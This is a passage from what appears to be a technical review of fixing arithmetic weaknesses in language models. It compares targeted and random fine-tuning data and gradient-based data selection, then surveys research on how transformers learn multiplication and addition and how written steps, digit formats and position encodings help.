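The error bars are also too narrow, because Gupta and colleagues tested each trained model several times, which captures the randomness in its answers but not the randomness in training. The randomness in training appears to be large, since CRAFT's legal average for Qwen3-4B is 53.0% in the main results but 50.4% in the experiment on tree levels. This 2.6-point difference is twice CRAFT's lead over EvalTree for this student and close to its 3.1-point lead over random data. The finance gains of 8.4 and 5.9 points are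 much harder to attribute to chance.

An average can also hide large losses on individual tests. Qwen3-8B's finance average was one point higher with CRAFT than with random data, but its score on FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings, was 12.7% with CRAFT and 21.8% with random data. On TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, it scored 36.5% with CRAFT and 48.8% with random data. Higher scores on three tests that only require sorting text into categories, such as positive or negative, offset these losses. For repairing financial arithmetic in this model, random data worked better on two of the three relevant tests. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, improved on all six finance tests.

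The random control lacks CRAFT's ability tree as well as its targeting. CRAFT's generator receives a description of an ability along with its neighbours in the tree, which helps keep the prompts varied. A cleaner control would pick nodes from the same tree at random, whether or not the student was weak there. That would separate the benefit of knowing the student's weaknesses from the benefit of having a well-organised list of topics.

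### A comparison with 25,000 questions

The Alibaba team ran a more closely matched comparison on a 2-billion-parameter model. They generated questions from technical documents, had the model answer each one eight times, and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 5. After dropping the extreme scores, they treated questions with a low average as weaknesses and had a teacher write answers based on the source documents.

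They then continued training the model in three ways, with equal numbers of tokens: on documents alone, on documents plus 25,000 targeted question-and-answer pairs, and on documents plus 25,000 pairs drawn uniformly from all the questions. On 5,000 held-out questions, the average score was 2.159 with documents alone, 2.217 with the targeted pairs and 2.206 with the uniformly drawn pairs.

Targeted pairs gained 0.058 over documents alone and untargeted pairs gained 0.047, so about four fifths of the benefit came from training on questions and answers of any kind. In a question-by-question comparison, the targeted model gave the reference answer a higher probability than the untargeted model did 51.6% of the time. *IndustryLLM* calls the margin "modest", which is fair. The improvement could still be larger on the weakest topics, since these results are averaged over many questions.

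A before-and-after comparison would have credited the whole 0.058 to the diagnosis.

### Choosing examples by their gradients

Developers often already have a large collection of examples and only need to choose from it. They can match examples by topic, but this can select the wrong ones, as in the ellipse problem, where the model needed practice in solving equations. Another approach is to estimate how training on each example would change the model.

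The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer. Its gradient is a list with one entry for every weight, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step on an example z moves the weights θ in the opposite direction:

new θ = θ − η∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the step is small, its effect on the questions that the developer cares about is approximately:

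fall in target loss ≈ η × ⟨∇L(target), ∇ℓ(z)⟩

The angle brackets mean that the two gradients are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. If a model has only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a target gradient of (2, 1), an example with the gradient (1, 1) lowers the target loss by 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03. An example with the gradient (1, −2) leaves the loss unchanged, and one with (−1, 0) raises it by 0.02. The best examples have gradients that point in much the same direction as the target's.

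Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, show that the total improvement is the sum of these effects over the whole of training. This creates a circular problem, because the weights at each step depend on which examples the developer has chosen. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, get around it with a short warm-up run on part of the collection. They save the model at several points and give each example a score:

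score(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ × cos(Γᵢ(z), gᵢ)

For saved model i, ηᵢ is the average learning rate, Γᵢ(z) is the gradient of example z after an adjustment for the training algorithm, and gᵢ is the average gradient of a few target questions. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Xia and colleagues report that training on the 5% of a collection ranked highest by this score beat training on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points, and often beat training on the entire collection. They also found that the method was better than topic matching at picking examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target.

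However, the scores depend heavily on the warm-up. Yang and colleagues ran LESS six times with the same collection and target, changing only the warm-up data. The overlap between the top 500 examples from any two runs ranged from 7% to 67%. Models trained on the selected data scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on a question-answering test, while training on the whole collection gave 62.3. A single good result from this kind of selection may therefore be partly due to a lucky warm-up.

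### When the collection already resembles the target

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why careful data selection sometimes easily beats random choice and sometimes loses to it. Selection can improve a model's final result (advancement) or get the model to the same result sooner (acceleration). If the collection and the target are the same kind of data, training on the whole collection already minimises the loss on the target, so with enough training, selection cannot improve the final result.

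They tested this by training a model with 1.1 billion weights on mathematical web pages. The full collection had 5 billion tokens, and each selection method kept 3 billion. In one version of the experiment, the target was a further sample of the same web pages. In the other, it was a set of mathematics questions with answers. Everything else stayed the same, including the eight tests, mostly of mathematics. The scores are average percentages:

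| Training data | Target: more of the same web pages | Target: questions with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Random selection | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| RHO-1 | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| BLADE | 17.5 | 31.3 |

RHO-1 and BLADE use the target to select training data. With web pages as the target, RHO-1 did worse than random selection and BLADE did only slightly better. With questions as the target, both did far better than training on the whole collection. Three other methods that don't use a target scored between 14.3% and 14.9%, below random selection.

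The advantage of selection can also disappear as training continues. In an experiment with a smaller model, Wang and colleagues compared five ways of adjusting the mix of text sources with giving every source an equal share. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Partway through training, one method's perplexity was 3.5 points lower than that of equal shares. By the end, all five methods were between 19.66 and 20.17, and equal shares had reached 19.71. When the target was a source missing from the training data, all five methods still beat equal shares by at least eight points.

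To predict which case applies, they propose a measure that needs only one ordinary training run. For a single collection and a single target, it is:

Δ = |[L(target) − L(collection)] − [Lref(target) − Lref(collection)]|

L is the model's loss after ordinary training. Lref is the loss of a reference model that has not trained on the collection. Subtracting Lref corrects for some text being harder for any model to predict. If the trained model's losses are 1.9 on the target and 1.6 on the collection, and the reference model's are 2.1 and 2.0, then Δ is |(1.9 − 1.6) − (2.1 − 2.0)| = 0.2.

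In the web page experiment, Δ was 0.016 for the matching target and 0.158 for the questions. As Wang and colleagues gradually replaced web pages with questions in the target, Δ rose and BLADE's lead over the whole collection grew from 0.3 to 14.1 points. They warn that there may still be something to correct when Δ is near zero, because an average loss can miss some differences. A capability gap may affect only a small part of the target, so a developer should calculate Δ on questions from the suspected gap alone.

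This may explain the small margin in the Alibaba experiment, where the targeted and untargeted questions came from the same supply. CRAFT's lead could be due entirely to faster learning, since its budget was only 1,000 examples and Gupta and colleagues did not try a larger one. That would still be a useful gain for a developer limited to 1,000 examples.

### Selectors that barely respond to the target

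A selection method can also choose mostly the same data whatever target it is given. Lee and colleagues gave several methods five different targets, each a set of 50 problems from a different mathematics competition or exam. For each target, the methods chose 10,000 long worked solutions from the same collection of 93,733. Two random selections of that size would share about 1,070 solutions. For LESS, the average overlap between selections for different targets corresponds to about 7,800 shared solutions.

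They then ran a stricter test, replacing the problems in the AIME set with unrelated ones whose solutions were about as long and as hard for the model to predict. Simple gradient matching ranked the collection in almost the same order as before, with a correlation of 0.86.

The cause seems to be that the gradients of long solutions have a lot in common. Out of thousands of directions, 50 accounted for about 87% of the variation among these gradients, and the strongest mostly tracked the length of the solution and the size of its gradient. DeGMatch subtracts the average gradient, removes those 50 directions and compares what is left, which lowered the correlation to 0.28.

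On the same eight mathematics tests as before, the results were:

| 10,000 solutions chosen by | Tokens (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| LESS | 70.6 | 57.0 |
| Greatest length | 142.3 | 58.7 |
| DeGMatch | 86.9 | 60.7 |

LESS beat random choice but lost to picking the longest solutions, which requires no knowledge of the target. DeGMatch did best, using far fewer tokens than the longest solutions but 44% more than the random ones. Each method had only one training run. A test on a smaller model was fairer to random choice, which selected 18.2 million tokens to DeGMatch's 14.7 million. DeGMatch still scored 16.1% across four competitions, compared with 14.6% for random choice.

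Before training, any developer can easily test a selection method by changing the target and checking whether the method selects different data. If the selection hardly changes, the method is not targeting anything. A selection that does change may still be poor, since the method whose choices varied most between targets scored only 57.1%.

### When targeting should pay

Targeting should help most when the skill is rare in the data that the model would otherwise train on. For example, about 16% of random three-digit sums carry in every column, so an untargeted set of 1,000 sums already contains about 160 of them. A targeted set of the same size contains about six times as many, but the model may not need the extra examples. Only about 0.25% of random ten-digit sums carry in every column, so an untargeted set of 1,000 would contain two or three, and a targeted set would contain about 400 times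 as many.

Targeting is less attractive when the diagnosis takes a lot of computing. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, scoring the collection with LESS took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, and training on 10,000 selected solutions took 60 to 70. A developer with a single gap to repair could have used the scoring time for about three more training runs, though the scores can be reused for other targets. In arithmetic, the diagnosis takes almost no computing, so even a small benefit from targeting would justify it.

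If it isn't clear whether a gap is rare enough to need targeted data, the developer can train one copy of the model on a small targeted set and another on an untargeted set of the same size, then repeat the comparison with both sets doubled. If the targeted copy's lead shrinks as the sets grow, this suggests that targeting only saves training time and that more ordinary problems would have the same effect.

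## What language models learn from extra arithmetic examples

A developer who adds more arithmetic problems, targeted or not, assumes that the model can learn the missing skill from questions and answers alone. When a model has to multiply without written steps, it learns to predict some digits of the answer much better than others from these examples. Working out 592 × 392 by hand shows why.

### Multiplying column by column

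Each column of the answer collects the products of certain pairs of digits. Tens times ones gives tens, for example, and tens times tens gives hundreds. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out the procedure for column k, where the ones are column 0:

column sum = sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

total = column sum + carry from column k − 1

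digit = total mod 10

carry = ⌊total / 10⌋

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are digits of the two numbers. "Mod 10" keeps only the last digit of the total, and the brackets mean rounding down. A total of 36 therefore gives the digit 6 and a carry of 3.

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2×2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tens | 2×9 + 9×2 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
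| Hundreds | 2×3 + 9×9 + 5×2 | 97 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Thousands | 9×3 + 5×9 | 72 | 10 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Ten thousands | 5×3 | 15 | 8 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 232,064.

The ones digit needs only one product. The hundreds column has three products of its own, more than any other column, and the carry into it depends on the three products to its right. With five-digit numbers, the middle column has five products and ten to its right. Small mistakes in the middle also spread. If the tens column passed on a carry of 2 instead of 3, the hundreds total would be 99 and the answer would be 231,964.

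A small change to the last digits of two numbers can change even the first digit of their product. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856, but 317 × 317 is 100,489. Usually, though, the first digits of the two numbers are enough for a good guess at the first digit of the product.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, calculated how much a few digits of the question reveal about each digit of the answer. They used relative information gain:

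relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y given X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about an answer digit, and H(Y given X) is the uncertainty that remains once certain digits of the question are known. The score is 0 if those digits don't help and 1 if they settle the answer digit. For two three-digit numbers, the pair of last digits scores 1 for the last digit of the answer, and the pair of first digits scores 0.79 for the first. The best pair scores only about 0.1 for the second digit or the second-to-last, and no pair reaches 0.01 for the two middle digits.

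### Accuracy digit by digit

Older models without extra training sometimes did worse on easier digits. Llama 2 was confident about the first digit of 592 × 392 but not the last, even though the last is easier to compute. Gambardella and colleagues found the same pattern with longer numbers. On ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers, the version with 13 billion weights gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit 0.13, barely more than the 0.10 expected from guessing.

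When the researchers supplied all the correct digits before the last one, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 0.43, even though the earlier digits should have made no difference. Gambardella and colleagues suspect that a wrong digit changes a model's internal state in a way that makes further wrong digits more likely. The length of the answer may also have been part of the problem. On 592 × 392, the models' most common output in place of the last digit was an end-of-text marker, so they often stopped after five digits.

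Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on between 6,480 and 64,800 multiplications, with a separate token for every digit. After this training, both models got the first and last digits of answers to new problems right more than 95% of the time. In the middle of the longer answers, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. Training on ten times as many examples did not remove this dip.

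Scoring only whole answers can hide this partial progress. Suppose a model gets each of the four outer digits of a six-digit answer right 95% of the time, and each of the two middle digits right 10% of the time. It gets two thirds of all digits right, but if errors on different digits are independent, fewer than 1% of its answers are completely correct.

To explain the dip, Deng and colleagues measured how well simple rules could predict each digit of the answer. They replaced some digits of the question with zeros, multiplied what was left, and checked whether the digit in a given place was still correct. Two of the question's digits are enough to predict the ones digit, but a reliable rule for a middle digit needs most of them. The models' accuracy closely followed how well the simplest rules worked, which Deng and colleagues take as evidence of shortcuts. But a model gradually learning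 the real procedure would probably also master the easy digits first, so the better test is whether it ever learns the middle ones.

### Training on most of the possible problems

Much denser coverage of the possible problems can teach a model to get the whole answer right, at least for numbers of the lengths used in training. Dziri and colleagues listed every multiplication up to three digits by three and four digits by two, about 1.8 million problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80% of these and kept the rest for validation and testing. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones.

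Neural networks sometimes learn a general rule long after they have fitted their training data, which researchers call grokking. To see whether this would happen with GPT-3, Dziri and colleagues continued training it for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. Accuracy on larger problems did not improve. They estimated that training on every multiplication problem up to five digits by five would cost $12 million, and nothing in their results suggests that the model could then have solved six-digit problems.

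Dense coverage did not always work, even within the training range. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four digits. They gave each digit its own token, in case GPT-3's tokenizer had caused the earlier failures. The model still failed on three-digit problems.

Dziri and colleagues then broke the problems into single steps and counted how often the same sequences of steps appeared in the training data. These sequences were much more common for test problems that the model got right than for those it got wrong. They take this as a sign that the model matches familiar pieces of calculations instead of applying a general method. This is only a correlation, though, and problems with unusual steps may also be harder in other ways.

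### Numbers longer than any in training

Addition extends to longer numbers more easily, because each column involves only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small models from scratch to add numbers of up to five digits, then tested them on numbers of up to 20 digits.

The results depended on how the models encoded each digit's position. Absolute positions number the places in a sequence, so a model trained on five-digit numbers gets no practice with a sixth place. Relative positions give the distance between digits, and the distances used in training still apply when the numbers get longer. All the models added five-digit numbers perfectly, but the best result on six-digit sums was 3.1% with absolute positions and 100% with relative positions. The best results with relative positions were still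 99.9% at ten digits and 98.3% at 15.

Performance then dropped sharply. The best model in this comparison got only 21.3% of 20-digit sums right, though another version reached 57%. Almost all of that version's errors were on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row. Most of its wrong answers had only a few wrong digits, usually at the start of the number. It had apparently learned most of a general procedure for addition but could not apply it reliably to numbers that long.

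The same change did not fix multiplication. Models that were almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers got 0% right when the first number had six digits. With a two-digit multiplier, the best accuracy was 16.9% for six-digit numbers and 0% for seven-digit numbers.

#### Mixing in a few long examples

Jelassi and colleagues next tried to teach a model to multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit numbers. Fine-tuning a model that already handled five-digit numbers took about 1,000 long examples, and afterward the model could no longer multiply the shorter numbers. When they instead included just 50 long examples among 5,000 from the beginning of training, the model reached almost 100% accuracy on both lengths.

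The number 50 understates how much the model trained on long problems. It seems to count the 35-digit numbers, each of which appeared with many different three-digit multipliers. The model went through this set about 1,500 times, so it trained on a long problem about 75,000 times. It still could not have memorised the answers to the test problems, because there are 9 × 10³⁴ numbers with 35 digits.

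The model had not learned to multiply numbers of every length, however. After training on five-digit and 35-digit numbers, it failed on the lengths between them. When Jelassi and colleagues mixed in 500 examples covering every length from 6 to 35 digits, accuracy exceeded 95% at all of those lengths. When they included only even lengths, the model learned only those. The model therefore learned a method that worked for new numbers, but it needed examples of each length to apply the method there.

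A developer who needs a model to handle long numbers should therefore include examples of every required length in the main training mixture. A released model has already finished its main training, so the closest equivalent is to mix long problems with shorter ones during fine-tuning, though these experiments did not test that.

### How models add and subtract internally

Test scores can show where a model's method stops working, but not what the method is. To identify the method, researchers change parts of the network while it solves a problem and observe the effect on the answer.

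In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested which components of four models, including Llama 3 8B, matter for solving short problems such as 226 − 68. They first saved the model's internal activity on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. They then ran the model on 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with the saved version. The component mattered if this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely.

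In Llama 3 8B, a few components copied information about the numbers and the operation to the end of the question, and later layers used it to produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

Most of the important neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron made certain answers slightly more likely, and the correct answer usually received the most support. For example, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. A rule for answers that end in 8 leaves only 158, 168 and 178, and further rules can narrow these to 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

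To test the explanation, the researchers switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. A single rule was rarely essential because several others supported the same answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each of the later layers reduced accuracy almost to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

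Llama 3 8B's wrong answers did not seem to come from missing rules. On average, slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they supported the correct answer a little less. Extra examples might therefore help by strengthening rules that the model already has. Nikankin and colleagues suggest instead that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or model design. They tested neither repair.

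Their results cover only numbers small enough to fit in a single token, up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B. A model with a separate token for each digit may work differently. The researchers also chose the categories of rules themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise.

#### Two paths to one sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers approximate part of the model with units that are easier to interpret, called features, using a method that *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. They trace how these features affect one another, then change them in the original model to check the result.

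For 36 + 59, one path in the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together, these gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model for its method, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model can therefore learn to explain the school method without using it to calculate.

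The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside written sums. One case was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted 1995 as the year of publication, in effect adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model used the same piece of arithmetic in very different contexts.

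This evidence still comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they try, and that they chose successful examples to present. More recently, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links success in a new format to reuse of the same internal components.

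### Why standard training misses the middle digits

Bai and colleagues compared a network that failed at multiplication with networks of the same design that succeeded. They trained a tiny two-layer model from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, about 0.1% of the possible pairs. The model had to give the answer directly, starting with the ones digit.

| Training | What they added to the questions and answers | Whole answers correct |
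|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Less than 1% |
| Implicit chain of thought | Written working, which they removed gradually during training | 100% |
| Running totals | A second prediction task, the total in each column | 99% |

A larger version with 12 layers also scored below 1% with standard training, so the successful small models did not simply have more capacity.

To find the difference, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful model, which was trained with disappearing steps, each answer digit responded to all the question digits it depends on, while in the standard model the middle answer digits did not. The researchers also estimated the running total for each column from the models' internal activity, and their estimates were much more accurate for the successful model.

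The first layer of the successful two-layer model combined pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer retrieved the products needed for the current column. For a hundreds digit, these were the three products in that column and the ones that determine the carry. In its final form, the model did this without writing any intermediate steps.

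With standard training, the model quickly learned the ones, the tens and the first digit of the answer. It learned the hundreds later, but never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the first digit, even though training kept adjusting the weights to correct them. This may be because, as Dziri and colleagues calculated, one pair of question digits gives almost no information about a middle digit, so learning a single product barely improves the prediction. The model may have to combine several products correctly before training can reinforce any of them.

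#### Adding the running totals

The running totals provide feedback on the part of the calculation that the model was missing. For 592 × 392, they would be 4, 36, 100, 82, 23 and 2, the values in the "Total" column of the worked example. Bai and colleagues added a small component that had to predict these values from the output of the second layer's attention heads, which gather information from earlier in the text. The training objective became:

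loss = loss on the answer + λ × average squared error in the totals

The number λ sets how much weight the totals get in training. Training now rewarded the model for representing each total even when it still got the digit wrong. The model learned the outer digits first, then the digits further in, until it could produce the whole answer. A model that is accurate only on the outer digits may therefore be at an early stage of learning the full calculation, or it may have stopped at shortcuts.

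This repair used the same multiplication problems, so the model had not failed for lack of data. But Bai and colleagues had to know which intermediate value to supply, and they acknowledge that their solution is specific to this task. They also tested only four-digit numbers, so the successful models may not have been able to multiply longer ones. Standard training does not always fail, either. They cite an earlier model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

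#### A challenge from 2026

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is difficult for models because numbers are written as a single line of text, where digits that belong together can be far apart. The paper instead arranges the digit pairs in a two-dimensional grid, so that each step needs only information from nearby cells. With this arrangement, a model with only 321 weights is enough for multiplication.

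This is consistent with the account of what went wrong in the standard model, which received its numbers in a line and failed to connect the right digits. The new result shows that this problem is not inherent to multiplication. However, the grid already brings together the digits that need multiplying, which is much of what the tiny model had to learn. Users type numbers in a line, so a developer repairing a language model would still have to teach it to connect the right digits.

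### Partial rules as memorising or generalising

Memorising is not always the easiest way for a model to fit its training data. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small network to add and multiply numbers from 0 to 127 in binary. After training on three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs for each operation, the network was almost perfect on the rest. It needed fewer than 50 passes through the data to learn addition and about 250 to learn multiplication.

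They then replaced the answers to the addition problems with random ones, so the network could only memorise. After 1,000 passes, it reproduced just 87.8% of the training answers and made no progress on new problems. The real answers were easier to learn because they followed a pattern.

Some of the new problems in the first experiment were probably training problems with the factors swapped, such as 25 × 14 and 14 × 25. Because the training set contained three quarters of all pairs, swapped problems could account for about three quarters of the correct answers, but not for almost perfect accuracy. The network must have learned something that applied to new pairs, though Maltoni and Ferrara's main test did not include larger numbers.

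Learning a partial rule involves both memorising and generalising. A model may memorise that 2 × 2 ends in 4 and use this to correctly predict the last digit of the product of any two numbers that end in 2. People similarly use a memorised multiplication table to work out products they have never seen. Such a model has done more than memorise its examples, but it may still be unable to combine what it has learned into a complete answer.

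Some of the rules that models learn from arithmetic examples extend to longer numbers than others. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to give only the last two digits of a product, using numbers of up to five digits. The best model was 100% accurate on 35-digit numbers. When the task was to give the last three digits, the best accuracy was 97.9% at ten digits, 55.1% at 30 and 6.4% at 35. For the full product, the best accuracy was zero at six digits. Extra three-digit problems may therefore teach a model a rule for the last digit that works at any length, while the rest of what it learns fails as soon as the numbers get longer.

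## Repairing arithmetic with written steps, digit formats and calculators

Training a model on more multiplication questions and answers, without written steps, teaches it the outer digits of a product but often not the middle ones. Other repairs change what the model writes before its answer, change how it receives the digits, or have another program do the calculation. Most of the experiments with written steps and digit formats date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now small or outdated. These experiments are still useful because they compare each change with training on answers alone.

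### Writing out partial products

Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on about a million arithmetic problems that a program had generated. For multiplication, the example answers split the smaller number and multiplied by one piece at a time. In this format, 592 × 392 becomes:

592 × 392 = 592 × (300 + 90 + 2)

= 592 × 300 + 592 × 90 + 592 × 2

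= 177,600 + 53,280 + 1,184

= 230,880 + 1,184

= 232,064

Each product uses only one non-zero digit of 392, and the model adds only two numbers at a time. It can read its earlier results in the text, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation internally before it writes the first digit of the answer.

The resulting model, Goat, multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 96.9% of the time. When Liu and Low trained on four-digit products without the steps, accuracy stayed at zero. They also removed one kind of step at a time and found that the additions at the end mattered most, while the lines that split 392 and expand the brackets made little difference.

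For addition, training on answers alone was enough. Goat, which was trained on numbers of up to 16 digits, added two 16-digit numbers correctly 97.6% of the time without writing out steps. Its accuracy fell gradually from 17 digits on.

Asking for steps helped much less than training on them. In May 2023, Liu and Low told GPT-4 to solve the problems step by step, and it improved only slightly. It misaligned digits, miscopied numbers and got partial products wrong.

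Newer models can also make addition errors when they multiply. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and correctly wrote the partial products 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After reinforcement learning, it got the sum right. A developer who saw only the final answer might have written more multiplication problems when the model needed practice in addition.

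### Writing the last digit first

A person adding 128 and 367 starts with the ones and carries to the left, but a model normally writes the 4 of 495 first. That digit depends on whether the columns to its right produce a carry. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained models to write the answer backwards, as 594. Each digit then depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the previous column.

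A model with 10.6 million weights was trained from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. With the answer's digits in the usual order, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With the digits reversed, it jumped to almost 100% somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

Training on detailed written steps needed only 1,000 examples, but each one took 281 tokens, compared with 15 for a reversed sum. Reversing the answer therefore needed the fewest tokens of any method.

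The choice of steps also matters. Lee and colleagues compared two sets of steps for subtraction, and the set that began by deciding which number was larger gave considerably worse results. The model often got this comparison wrong and then did the remaining steps correctly.

Another experiment replaced the digit sums and carries in the training examples with random values but kept the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. A correct final answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the written steps.

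These formats did not teach the model to add numbers of lengths missing from its training data. After training on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers, it could add neither two-digit nor four-digit numbers. Another model, trained on detailed steps for adding numbers of up to three digits, had to add 8,465 and 3,541. It dropped a digit from each, correctly added 846 and 351, and answered 1,197 instead of 12,006.

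For repairing a released model, the most relevant results come from GPT-3, which the researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for each task and format. These are the scores for its largest version:

| Training format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Answer in the usual order | 34.0% | 84.8% |
| Reversed answer | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Brief steps | 88.7% | 15.4% |
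| Detailed steps | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Reversing the answer's digits helped with addition but hurt subtraction. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-3, unlike a model trained from scratch, had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers. A developer should therefore test a new format on the model that needs the repair, and test each operation separately.

Writing the answer's digits in reverse is not enough for a model to learn multiplication. The models that Bai and colleagues trained wrote the ones digit first and still failed unless they also learned from intermediate results. Reversal also doesn't make a model learn addition in the order people do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small models adding four numbers learned the highest digits first, whether or not they wrote the answer in reverse.

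### Single digits, groups of digits and whole numbers

Liu and Low attribute much of Goat's success to LLaMA's tokenizer, which makes every digit a separate token. Several other models they trained on the same data, including OPT and Pythia, struggled even with addition. But the models differed in more than their tokenizers, so this comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 7,481 becomes 748 and 1. In the sum 7,481 + 748, the token 748 stands for 7,480 in the first number and 748 in the second. This may explain why, in Liu and Low's tests, GPT-4 added two 16-digit numbers correctly 94.1% of the time but only 9.4% of the time when one of the numbers had eight digits.

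In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in later models. They asked models to add two random numbers of the same length, from one to 100 digits. GPT-5, which also groups digits in threes, was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the numbers, it usually shifted one of them by three places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to use single-digit tokens, usually shifted by one place.

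Models that used single-digit tokens made more alignment errors overall, so these tokens are not a complete solution. An easier change is to add separators that group the digits from the right, so that 7,481 becomes 7 and 481. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved GPT-4's accuracy without any training.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave each number a single token. Their method, BitTokens, uses the 64-bit binary format in which computers commonly store decimals. The format writes 592 as 1.15625 × 2⁹ and 392 as 1.53125 × 2⁸. To multiply them, a model can add the exponents and multiply the other two factors:

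1.15625 × 1.53125 × 2⁹⁺⁸ = 1.7705078125 × 2¹⁷ = 232,064

Small models trained from scratch with BitTokens became almost perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing numbers. However, they were trained on 30 million examples per task, and Kreitner and colleagues did not test the method in a large model. The format also holds only 15 to 17 significant digits, so it can't represent longer numbers exactly.

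### Marking each digit's place

Another way to keep digits aligned is to label each digit with its column. In one format from earlier research, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9, with the digits reversed and the letter "a" marking the ones. This requires only new training data, but it doubles the length of the answer. Results also varied between training runs, from near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums.

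In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built the markers into the model. Their Abacus embeddings add a label to each digit's internal representation to show its place in the number. When numbers are written with the ones digit first, all ones digits get the same label, all tens digits get the next, and so on.

A model trained only on labels 1 to 20 would not have learned to use label 21. McLeish and colleagues therefore started the count at a random number from 1 to 100 during training. The ones digit might be labelled 37 and the tens digit 38, so the model trained on high labels even when the numbers were short.

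Small models with these labels were trained from scratch on 20 million sums of up to 20 digits. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, a standard design averaged 92.9% accuracy. A version that used the same layers repeatedly and gave each layer the original question again averaged 99.1%. The models could handle up to about 120 digits, close to the highest label in training, and a developer can raise this limit by training with higher labels.

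Similar models trained on a mix of addition and subtraction also learned to add and subtract longer numbers. The multiplication results were more limited. The models were almost perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, but they had trained on numbers of those lengths. McLeish and colleagues did not test the method on ordinary language. The method also requires changing the model, so a developer can't apply it to a released model through corrective data alone.

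### Removing the written steps gradually

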